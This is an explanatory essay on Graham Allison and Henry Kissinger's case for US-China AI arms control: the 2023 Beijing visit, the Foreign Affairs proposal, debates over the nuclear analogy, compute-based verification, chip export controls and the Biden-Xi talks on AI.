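# Graham Allison on US-China AI Dialogue, Kissinger's Legacy and the Biden-Xi Agreements

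## Allison, Kissinger and the July 2023 visit to Beijing

Graham Allison is an American political scientist at Harvard who has spent most of his career studying nuclear weapons and how governments make decisions in a crisis. In October 2023, he and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, published *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an essay urging the United States and China to begin arms control for artificial intelligence. Arms control means limits on weapons or their use that rivals accept, tacitly or by treaty, to lower the risk of war while they continue to compete. A month after the essay, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI. In November 2024, they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

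Allison became known for *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In it he explained the crisis in three ways: as the reasoned moves of two national governments, as the output of large organisations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. He was the first dean of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. He advised Ronald Reagan's defense secretary in the 1980s and, as Charlie Rose's *Professor Graham Allison* recounts, became an assistant secretary of defense under Bill Clinton in 1993.

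Outside the field, Allison is best known for Thucydides's Trap, his term for the heightened danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison counted sixteen such rivalries over five centuries, twelve of which ended in war, and asked whether the United States and China would be next. Chinese leaders have never much liked the idea. Zichen Wang's *Xi Jinping on the Thucydides Trap* (2024) collects Xi's public uses of the phrase. In Seattle in 2015, Xi denied that any such trap existed but warned that major countries could create one for themselves by miscalculating. In October 2023, he told visiting US senators that it was "not inevitable". He raised it again with President Donald Trump in May 2026.

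### What Allison took from Kissinger

Allison first met Kissinger as a student. In his December 2023 remembrance, *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life*, he recalls enrolling in Kissinger's Harvard course on international relations in 1965 and then working as his course assistant. When Richard Nixon made Kissinger national security adviser, Allison stayed at Harvard but consulted for Kissinger's staff, sometimes on the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis, which John F. Kennedy had given a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear catastrophe.

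Both admirers and critics call Kissinger a master of realpolitik, the pursuit of national interest with little regard for ideals. Allison accepts the label ("of course, he was") but thinks it leaves out the lesson Kissinger most wanted to teach, which he calls "the moral idealism of realism". Such a statesman advances one state's interests, but his larger purpose is to build a workable order among states that prevents catastrophic war. Allison traces this idealism to Kissinger's experience of Nazism and of a war that killed more than 50 million people.

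History was to be the main guide, but Allison quotes the warning of his teacher, Kissinger, that history is "not a cookbook offering pretested recipes". It teaches by analogy, by showing what followed from actions in comparable situations, and each generation has to work out for itself which situations are comparable. By that reasoning, nobody can apply the rules of nuclear arms control to a new technology without first showing that the two cases are alike in the ways that matter.

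Allison's example of this realism in practice is détente, the policy that Nixon and Kissinger adopted toward the Soviet Union. They recognized that a full-scale nuclear war could destroy the United States completely, so they looked for ways to constrain the rivalry, without denying that it was fundamental, and keep the superpowers from stumbling into a hot war.

In his first book on nuclear weapons, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, Kissinger argued for "limited nuclear war", but he gave the idea up once further analysis persuaded him that a limited war would probably not stay limited. Four decades after entering the White House, he joined three other veterans of US security policy in calling for a world free of nuclear weapons. Yet when Allison asked him in 2013 what he would have told a president whose country was under nuclear attack, Kissinger replied, "I have no answer." Allison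 admires him for never settling the matter, but this also means that the man he offers as a model for AI left the hardest nuclear question open.

### The seminar on the "Kissinger question"

Kissinger came to AI late and partly by accident. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, persuaded him to attend a lecture on it at the Bilderberg conference, a private gathering of American and European elites, according to TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*. In May 2023 Kissinger told CBS, "I am now trying to do what I did with respect to nuclear weapons," explaining that he meant calling attention to AI's importance (Fortune, 2023). He thought AI's speed would make it a problem in a crisis.

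When Kissinger first told Allison that AI was the big new thing they had to understand, Allison answered that it was "a bridge too far" for two people with no technical training. Kissinger persisted, and Schmidt tutored them both.

For about two years before Kissinger's death he and Allison co-chaired a small seminar on what Allison calls the "Kissinger question": can anyone constrain the potentially most catastrophic applications of AI, and if so how? Allison names five members:

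- Schmidt
- Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind
- Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn
- Craig Mundie, formerly a senior executive at Microsoft
- James Manyika, a senior executive at Google

All five had held senior posts at technology companies, so they brought expertise that the seminar's chairmen lacked. They also had large commercial stakes in the technology. Allison sees the seminar's influence in books that Suleyman and Hoffman later published, and in *Genesis*, which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Mundie.

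Alma Mater's *Kissinger and the Future of AI* records Allison saying at a Harvard event in December 2025 that Kissinger had seen AI as "another generation of a somewhat analogous problem" to nuclear weapons. The word "somewhat" fits what Kissinger taught about history, and much of the dispute over the essay is about how far the analogy holds.

### Three meetings in Beijing

Kissinger made an unannounced trip to Beijing in July 2023, two months after his hundredth birthday. US-China relations were still poor after months of severe strain, and the two governments had only just resumed high-level visits.

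On 18 July Kissinger met the defence minister, Li Shangfu. The United States had imposed sanctions on Li in 2018 over Russian arms sales, and Li had refused to meet the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, while they remained in force. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Kissinger urged the two militaries to start talking again. The next day he met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, who told him that US policy needed "Kissinger-style diplomatic wisdom and Nixon-style political courage" and that nobody could transform or contain China.

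On 20 July Xi received Kissinger in Villa No. 5 of the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse. Kissinger had met Premier Zhou Enlai in the same building in 1971, on the secret trip that opened the way to Nixon's visit and eventually to diplomatic relations. The fullest official record of the 2023 conversation is the Chinese readout, the government's own published summary. Because Kissinger held no office, there was no American readout to compare it with.

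In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), Xi calls Kissinger "an old friend of China" and says the two countries have again reached a crossroads. He hopes that Kissinger and other "visionary people" in the United States will help bring relations back on track. Kissinger thanks Xi for the choice of villa and offers to keep working for mutual understanding. He also speaks of the "extreme importance" to China of the one-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China.

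US officials were polite about the trip but plainly annoyed. A State Department spokesman said Kissinger had gone "under his own volition" and was not acting for the government, according to Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China's top diplomat as Kerry wraps up climate talks*. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, was blunter about the meeting with Li. "It's unfortunate that a private citizen can meet with the defence minister" when the United States cannot, he said, as quoted in Geo News' *After repeated US diplomatic duds, Henry Kissinger steals show in China* (2023). Kissinger's access to Xi also compared awkwardly with that of serving officials. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, was in Beijing that week but did not see Xi. Nor had the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, on her recent visit, though Xi had received the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, in June.

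### Whether AI came up in Beijing

AI came up at least in Kissinger's meeting with Wang Yi on 19 July. The state broadcaster CGTN noted at the end of its report, *Attempts to 'transform' or 'contain' China are futile* (2023), that the two men had also discussed the Ukraine crisis and artificial intelligence. Caixin Global's *Kissinger Back in Beijing* (2023) and Global Times' *Wang Yi meets Kissinger, saying US' China policy needs Kissinger's diplomatic wisdom* (2023) reported the same. All three probably relied on a single official account, since they used the foreign ministry's photographs and their wording is similar. None reported what either man said about AI, or who brought it up.

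The evidence is thinner for the meeting with Xi. The ministry's readout does not mention AI, so it does not support the idea that Kissinger raised AI arms control with Xi in person. The omission is only weak evidence that the subject never came up, because readouts leave out a good deal.

The strongest later claim is in the Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025), an account of a talk by Schmidt. According to the foundation, Kissinger was at 100 "carrying out diplomatic efforts" to start AI arms limitation talks between the United States and China. The wording echoes the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Nixon years. The foundation gives no date or place and names no one on the Chinese side, and its description could as easily fit what Kissinger did in New York that autumn.

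Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) summarizes Allison's November 2024 conversation with Schmidt. The summary covers Cold War lessons for AI at length but does not mention the Beijing trip. The same is true of Alma Mater's account of their 2025 event. AI was a topic in Beijing in July 2023, but the public record does not show that Kissinger made a proposal there.

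### The offer to Wang Jisi

Kissinger made a clearer proposal on October 11, when he received Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States, in his New York office. Wang described the conversation after Kissinger's death, in a remembrance that Peking University republished. Kissinger fondly recalled the July visit and was moved that Beijing had received him with more ceremony than it had given senior US officials. He said he and Allison would soon publish an article with policy suggestions for the coming summit between Biden and Xi. He suggested that the governments and private institutions of both countries hold a dialogue on AI and do joint research on preventing its risks, and he offered to coordinate the American side of the unofficial talks.

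Diplomats call such talks Track II dialogue, meaning meetings between private experts from rival countries that have no official standing but are often reported back to their governments. Track II talks on AI already existed when Kissinger made his offer. According to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, had by July 2026 spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, so he must have started around 2019. Kissinger could have added access, because he was one of the few private Americans who could expect Xi to hear about their talks, as the July visit had just shown. He died seven weeks after making the offer.

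The account is limited as evidence because it is one man's recollection, written in a tribute. *Prof. Wang Jisi Meets with Dr. Henry Kissinger* (Hu, 2023), a short notice by a doctoral student who was in the room, confirms the date and the talk of July but lists only US-China relations, the Middle East and "other issues" as topics. Wang also suggests that Kissinger and Allison deserve some credit for the government dialogue on AI that followed, but he infers this from the order of events and offers no evidence of how their advice reached either president. Allison is more careful, writing only that the agreement gave Kissinger "some satisfaction".

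### Kissinger as a model

Many observers of the July visit thought Beijing was using Kissinger. Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, said in Pierson, Wang and Wong's *Frustrated by Biden, China courts old friends like Kissinger* that the welcome looked like "a deliberate Chinese strategy" of courting people who might change minds in Washington. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University similarly read the welcome as a sign that Beijing was anxious about how to persuade American elites to ease off. James Zimmerman, a former chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in Beijing, called the visit "nostalgia at best" in Semafor's *What Xi's meeting with 'old friend' Kissinger says about US-China relations* (2023). Kissinger also had money at stake. Hong Kong Free Press noted in its report of the Xi meeting that he had grown wealthy advising businesses on China.

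The evidence for this charge is good. Xi met Kissinger but not Kerry, and according to the readout, he asked Kissinger to keep helping. But the charge concerns what Beijing wanted from the visit, and a government can flatter a visitor for its own reasons and still listen to him. Kissinger could serve as a channel partly because he was useful to Beijing. A harder problem for anyone copying the method is that an envoy trusted by only one side cannot deliver much, and in July 2023 the White House was keeping its distance from Kissinger.

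The other objection concerns Kissinger's record. Hong Kong Free Press observed that many people regard him as an unindicted war criminal for helping extend the Vietnam War into Laos and Cambodia, backing coups in Argentina and Chile, and ignoring Pakistan's atrocities during Bangladesh's 1971 war of independence. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* applies the objection to AI. It describes a public event where someone asked how AI might strengthen democratic principles. Schmidt passed the question to Kissinger, who had dismissed Chile's voters as irresponsible before the coup there. Kissinger said that he did not yet know how to approach it.

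Allison comes closest to answering this criticism in the passage on the moral idealism of realism, where he says that people who see only realpolitik miss that its purpose was peace. This defends Kissinger's motives, but it does little to answer critics who object that he accepted terrible harm to people in smaller countries for the sake of order among the large ones. Such critics might well ask who would be harmed by an AI order that Washington and Beijing settled between themselves. Allison did discuss Kissinger's "failures and mistakes" with the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, in Goldsmith, Allison and Patja's *Graham Allison on Henry Kissinger* (2023). One can also accept the case against Kissinger in full and still think he was right about nuclear war, which is the part of his legacy that Allison's argument about AI needs.

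Allison has since faced the first of these charges himself. Madduri, Nakoulima and Yu reported in Harvard's student newspaper that in March 2024 he met Wang Yi alone and then met Xi with a group of American executives. Two months after the meetings, Charlie Parton, a former British diplomat, wrote that Chinese leaders see Allison because his theory lets them cite an intelligent American for their claim that the United States is trying to hold China down. Zichen Wang thinks Beijing is instead trying to blunt the theory, which might lead Americans to expect war. He argues that Beijing has kept disputing Thucydides's Trap in public and courts Allison as "damage control". Zichen Wang discloses that his employer had just produced a book of conversations with Allison.

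## The October 2023 proposal for AI arms control

Foreign Affairs published *The Path to AI Arms Control* on 13 October 2023. In it, Kissinger and Allison admitted that nobody could yet say whether AI would let small groups make deadly viruses or undermine nuclear deterrence. But their seminar had convinced them the danger was serious enough for governments to act at once and revise their choices as they learned more.

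### The nuclear history behind it

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders had not decided what to do with this monopoly. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed sharing it with the Soviet Union and Britain so that the three could stop the bomb from spreading. A committee under Dean Acheson, then undersecretary of state, went further and proposed a United Nations authority that would own every atomic weapon. The United States would hand over its bombs and share its secrets, and all countries would give up building their own. In 1946 President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate this at the UN, but the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

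The arms race that followed gave the two sides more than 60,000 weapons at its height. By 1962, US intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. Eventually each side could destroy the other no matter who fired first, a condition strategists called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

The superpowers accepted limits out of self-interest. To reduce the risk of mistakes, they informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they limited missile defenses so that neither would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Later treaties capped and then cut the number of missile launchers. Kissinger and Allison think the most consequential step was the effort to keep the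 bomb from spreading, which led to the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. They stress that some of this cooperation began while each side was still doing all it could to gain superiority.

### Why they reject a pause, a ban and a world authority

Before the essay appeared, Elon Musk had called for a six-month pause in AI development, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global body to control it. Kissinger and Allison think all three ideas repeat the failed plans of the 1940s, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They say no great power has ever declined to develop a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons, although the United States had promised to protect them.

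A six-month pause requires much less of a state than the Acheson plan did, since no state hands anything over and the pause ends on a set date. States have also renounced some weapons in advance. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2023, Lamberth and Scharre count biological weapons and blinding lasers among arms control's successes. But they also find that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, and both Washington and Beijing regard AI as extremely valuable.

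The authors do not think the nuclear rules carry over directly, and they name three differences:

- **Who builds it.** Governments developed nuclear weapons. Private companies are developing AI, in fierce competition, and are likely to give national interests too little weight.
- **How visible it is.** Bombs are physical objects that inspectors can count. AI is digital, and outsiders can hardly observe its development or use.
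- **How fast it moves.** Nuclear arms control took decades. The authors want restraints on AI before states build it into their security systems, which leaves no time for long negotiations.

The second of these is awkward for Kissinger and Allison's proposal. They write of the nuclear case, "Where it was feasible to verify what the adversary was doing, constraints emerged," but they do not explain how anyone would verify limits on AI.

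Allison later put more weight on the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The 2023 essay calls them "at least as significant as the similarities". A year later, in *The National Insecurity of AI*, his notes on an Aspen Strategy Group workshop, Allison called them "more salient" and wrote that AI is not just "nuclear weapons 2.0". He dismissed nationalizing the leading AI companies as "sheer fantasy". He expected the US government, barring a catastrophe, to be no more successful at limiting AI than it had been with social media.

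### What they asked for

Biden and Xi should talk privately about AI, perhaps right after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would tell the other:

- how he personally assesses the risks
- what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic applications
- how it makes sure that its companies are not exporting risks

"Arms control" describes where the conversation might lead, since none of these items sets a limit. The item on exports comes closest to arms control because it resembles nonproliferation.

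To prepare further rounds, the presidents would set up an advisory group, modeled on Track II dialogue, of American and Chinese AI scientists and others who had thought about the consequences. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* calls such talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments. *MAD problem* (2026), a magazine article on AI diplomacy, reports that participants in existing unofficial dialogues complain that the technical experts needed for real progress are often absent. The proposed group would help with that by including AI scientists.

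In the United States, the president and Congress would appoint a nonpartisan commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. It would propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing power needed to train the largest models and stress tests for extreme risks before release. Each company able to train such models would set up a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work.

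In the longer run, countries with advanced AI programs would negotiate an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the IAEA monitors nuclear material that stays in national hands, whereas the authority that Baruch proposed would have owned the bombs.

### Monopoly, duopoly, oligopoly

In the Aspen essay, Allison explains more precisely why enemies cooperated on nuclear weapons. Each superpower would have preferred to be the only one with the bomb. Failing that, it preferred sharing that position with its rival alone to being one of a few nuclear powers.

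If two rivals share this ranking and both already have the technology, neither can regain a monopoly without disarming the other, which could mean war. But they can still influence whether anyone else gets it. Since both prefer two holders to several, both gain by keeping third parties out, even if they don't trust each other. Allison attributes the nuclear nonproliferation regime to this shared interest. John F. Kennedy had predicted 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s, and there are nine today.

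The ranking does not explain why the two states should limit each other, because it concerns only how many states have the technology, not how much each has. Two states are a duopoly whether they have ten warheads each or 30,000. The ranking even gives them a reason to be suspicious, since each would still prefer a monopoly and might use a limit to get ahead.

Mutual limits need another premise, which in the Cold War was that neither side could win a nuclear war, so each gained by giving up a destabilizing weapon if the other did the same. Allison describes the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a bargain of this kind. He adds that each government wanted the other to keep tight control over its launch decisions. That wish also depends on fear of the rival's weapons and does not follow from the ranking.

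People disagree about whether anything similar holds for AI. *MAD problem* quotes Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, who told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." If he is right, each country has reason to want the other to take precautions. The article also quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the same month, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Someone who believes that has little reason to accept limits on the race itself.

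Allison wants the United States to compete with China in AI while negotiating limits with it. He believes the United States must remain the leader, calls the American national security community "virtually unanimous" on this, and assumes that Xi has the same ambition for China. The Cold War shows that a state can seek superiority and negotiate at the same time. But Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart.

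### The ranking applied to AI in 2026

The following test is the writer's own, not Allison's. The ranking supports joint action on AI today only if just two countries can make the most advanced models, their governments can decide who else gets those models, and both governments want to keep others out.

At the country level, the United States and China are still a duopoly, with 90% of the world's frontier computing power between them, according to *MAD problem*. But Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

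It is less clear that the governments are in charge. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Allison's ranking covers only the second. A company may profit from selling as widely as possible, whatever its government prefers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point to Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. They conclude that one private firm can now produce offensive cyber capability beyond what states can achieve. But Washington can still intervene when it is alarmed enough. Dodge and Hochberg also report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models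 as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release.

China's openness is the hardest fact to reconcile with the ranking. Its leading developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download, alter and run the models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop this but has so far judged the risk acceptable. Beijing also has good reasons to allow the releases, which put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, help start-ups find investment and talent, and undercut expensive American products. As the country that is behind, China may well prefer widely shared AI to a duopoly led by the United States.

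Two countries make the best AI models, but many others can download open models that are close to them in capability. Nuclear weapons could not spread this way. Running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware, however, so the third parties able to do it are mainly other states, companies and well-funded groups.

Both governments seem to want to keep the most dangerous models to themselves. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they discussed a protocol to keep what Bessent called "nonstate actors" away from the most powerful models, as Lawder of Reuters and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) both reported. This is the kind of cooperation we would expect from Allison's ranking.

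In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers running models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not remote access to models through software interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents used in defense, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports. The proposal looks more like an effort to protect China's own secrets than to join the United States in nonproliferation. An opinion column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear it can close off its open models, but is not doing so.

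On this evidence, the ranking fits possible future models better than present ones. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's interests could eventually push Beijing toward AI controls. Until a Chinese model frightens Beijing the way Mythos frightened Washington, China has more to gain from spreading its models than from protecting a duopoly with the United States.

### Whether the analogy misleads

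Some critics think nuclear comparisons do more harm than good because lessons from an unrelated field distract from the new rules AI needs. McNamara (2024) reports this view in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, and partly agrees with it. Nuclear weapons are a matter of military security, while AI affects all of society, and much of it is easy to copy once someone has paid to invent it. The nonproliferation treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force.

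But McNamara still finds the comparison useful. He suggests a Cold War method in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps pressing its rivals to match it. He thinks the European Union is most likely to go first because it cares less about military advantage. Kissinger and Allison, by contrast, leave the first moves to the United States and China.

Lamberth and Scharre prefer an older precedent. Between 1868 and 1938 the leading powers met more than fifteen times to discuss limits on weapons such as submarines, aircraft and poison gas. These weapons grew out of general-purpose industrial technology, much as military AI grows out of civilian software. Some of the rules failed because their drafters misjudged how armies would use the weapons. Before the First World War, for example, states banned only gas delivered by projectiles, and Germany released it from canisters. Lamberth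 and Scharre conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable but that states might agree to limit particular uses.

Dodge and Hochberg reject the idea of AI arms control. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, though Dodge and Hochberg edited it. They also expect China to cheat while American law makes the United States comply. Both arguments have force against a treaty with numerical limits, but much less against the conversation that Kissinger and Allison wanted first, which would have set no limits for either country to break.

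The best defense of Allison is that his argument relies little on the nuclear analogy. He concedes that AI differs from the bomb in more important ways than it resembles it, and he needs the history mainly to show that deadly enemies can find shared interests while they compete. The history does show that, but it also shows how easily such arrangements break down, which the 2023 essay does not address. Lamberth and Scharre cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as agreements that worked for a time and then collapsed. The essay lists both as achievements without mentioning that they ended.

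### The problem of chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China to deny it the hardware needed to dominate AI. Beijing responded in July 2023 by restricting exports of germanium and gallium, two metals important to the chip industry. Kissinger and Allison do not mention the American controls and say only that China lags in making advanced semiconductors.

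*AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist in the week of the Woodside summit, replied directly to this omission. It doubts that Washington can persuade Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while also trying to keep AI from spreading to China. It suggests that the United States may have to choose between containing China and containing the technology, because containing the technology requires China's help.

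Later events partly support them. When American officials and technical experts went to Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, China sent political officials who refused to talk about safety until Washington lifted the chip controls. *MAD problem* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks, who may well have been on the American side. Yet in 2026 China agreed to new talks with the controls still in place. Lawder reported that Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead. Bessent was defending his own government's policy, but the new talks show that chip controls need not prevent discussion. Binding limits would demand more of China than talks do, and nothing so far suggests that it would accept them while the controls remain.

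*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that international cooperation may not be needed if the United States can keep its lead through strong export controls and very strong security around its models. This argument is weaker if the lead is only a few months and Chinese developers then release comparable models publicly.

### Verification

Lamberth and Scharre explain that AI is hard to check because a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one and differ only in its software. Inspectors could examine the code, but a state might hesitate to expose its weaknesses to a rival, and it could install a different version after the inspectors left. States could instead limit features visible from outside. For example, they might ban all small armed drones, regardless of how intelligent they are, or set rules for how autonomous ships behave near other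 vessels. Neither approach would reveal whether a military was using AI in its nuclear command systems.

Computing power is the most promising target for arms control. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, and governments can track chips because they are physical objects. Even a system that missed some chips could work, since a violator would need a great many to gain much. Chips are therefore the best available basis for verifying an agreement between Washington and Beijing, even though they are also a source of trouble between them.

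In 2025 researchers developed this approach in more detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification that together would account for all of a country's large-scale AI computing. The country would have to show that its large computing clusters were busy with permitted work, leaving no capacity for anything else, so inspectors would not have to search for a forbidden project directly. If every claim in the scheme holds, a violation using large-scale computing is logically impossible, but the claims, including where the clusters are, are hard to establish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for limits on danger, on the grounds that AI safety is not yet understood well enough to measure danger itself.

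Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. They are right that inspectors can't verify how people use a finished model, and the compute-based schemes do little about small-scale use. Their claim that inspectors could not check computing either is less convincing, because large training runs need a lot of hardware in one or a few places.

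Two trends still work against the compute approach. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given result. Lamberth and Scharre note that the requirement for one standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. Controls on training also come too late once a developer publishes a model or a thief leaks it. An agreement that counted chips but allowed China's open releases would restrain the makers of the most advanced models but do little about the people who download them.

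Some forms of cooperation need much less checking. *MAD problem* suggests that the two countries could agree on how to test models for dangerous behavior and keep the results to themselves. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes this channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. She does not count it as arms control, because it restrains neither side and has no means of enforcement or verification. By that standard, the private conversation that Kissinger and Allison proposed for Biden and Xi would also have been a confidence-building measure.

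## The Woodside summit and the government talks on AI

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country house in Woodside, south of San Francisco. They had not spoken for a year. Kissinger and Allison had published their essay a month before the meeting.

### What the presidents agreed

The two leaders issued no joint statement, as Good Morning America noted, so the public has only each government's account of what they agreed on AI. The White House gave the subject one sentence in its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), writing that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. The Chinese notice, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), is two sentences long and reports only that the presidents agreed to establish such talks,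 without mentioning risk or safety.

A short news-agency notice is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted, but only the American wording specifies a purpose for the talks. A delegation working from the Chinese version, which names just the subject, could raise anything connected with AI, including chip exports.

Neither government promised to limit anything, disclose anything or even meet more than once. The same White House readout was much more specific about other subjects. The presidents set up a working group on illegal drugs and named two sets of military meetings that would resume, but they gave no date, agenda or level of official for the AI talks. The readout also lists arms control and nonproliferation, but not AI, among the fields in which officials would keep consulting each other, so the White House apparently did not think of the AI talks as arms control.

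Biden presented the talks modestly that evening. In The White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), he listed them third, after drugs and military contacts. He said experts from both countries would discuss risk and safety, and he described the day's steps as a way to find out "what's dangerous and what's acceptable".

The South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year* reported expectations that the presidents would agree to restrict AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. They announced neither restriction at the summit, but reached an understanding on nuclear weapons a year later in Lima.

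### Allison's three pillars

Kissinger died two weeks after the summit. In his remembrance, Allison wrote that he and Kissinger had urged the presidents to hold a "serious, extended discussion of AI arms control". He added that this had happened in San Francisco, where the presidents agreed to set up a working group on AI, and that it gave Kissinger "some satisfaction".

This goes further than the public record. The working groups in the American readout deal with drugs and climate, and neither government reported an extended discussion of AI. One may have taken place in private. Allison said a year later that outsiders did not know what the presidents had told each other during four hours of closed talks.

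Allison gave his most detailed interpretation of the summit in an interview on 17 December 2024 with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which has invited him to China several times. The interview appears in Peking University's *哈佛大学教授艾利森:中美有如“吴越同舟”,只有合作才能避免沉没* (2024). The title refers to Wu and Yue, two enemy states of ancient China whose people had to work together when they were in the same boat.

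Allison thinks the United States and China are in that position. They are bound to be fierce rivals in technology, trade and military power, but neither can survive nuclear weapons, climate change or pandemics without the other's cooperation. Kissinger had said their leaders needed a new "strategic concept", a way of thinking about the relationship that would let them compete and cooperate at the same time. Allison saw the outline of one in San Francisco. It combines fierce competition, continuous and candid private communication, and intense cooperation, especially where each nation's survival requires it. Without that communication, an accident or a third party could drag the rivals into a war that neither wants. Allison called this framework the most viable he had seen.

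The official record partly supports this reading. According to the White House, both presidents stressed managing competition responsibly, keeping lines of communication open and cooperating where they shared interests. These correspond to Allison's three pillars, although "responsibly managing" competition is milder than his "fierce competition". But the White House also wrote that the presidents were building on principles they had discussed in Bali in November 2022, so the idea was at least a year old by the summit.

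Allison also praised the summit to Xi directly in March 2024, when Xi received a group of Americans and Allison was invited to speak for five minutes. He commended Xi for laying a "solid foundation" with Biden. He then asked about the phrase "I am in you, and you are in me," which Xi had used with Senator Chuck Schumer the previous October. Allison does not mention raising AI in his account of the meeting.

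The three pillars are of limited help with AI because they don't show which activities belong under which pillar. Washington can treat chip controls as part of the competition, while Beijing can treat them as a failure to cooperate. Both would be acting within Allison's framework but would still have nothing to agree on. This is roughly what happened when the talks began.

### The essay's influence on the summit

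Kissinger described the essay to the scholar Wang Jisi in October, and Wang thought the essay deserved some credit for the AI talks. The timing is consistent with that view, and Kissinger had unusual access to Xi.

Officials were preparing the summit long before the essay appeared. Biden credited "several months of high-level diplomacy" between the two governments. Semafor's *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* describes frequent visits by officials to repair relations after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States early in 2023. These accounts cover the summit as a whole and do not show when officials added AI to the agenda. But Biden also said that nearly every major leader he met wanted to talk about AI, so he had reason to take an interest in it without the essay. Two weeks before Woodside, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from a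 summit in Britain.

The agreement's content also suggests that the essay had little direct influence. Neither government's account mentions the exchange of personal risk assessments that Kissinger and Allison had asked for. The two men had not asked the presidents for the limits on drones and nuclear command that observers expected before the summit, so those probably came from somewhere else.

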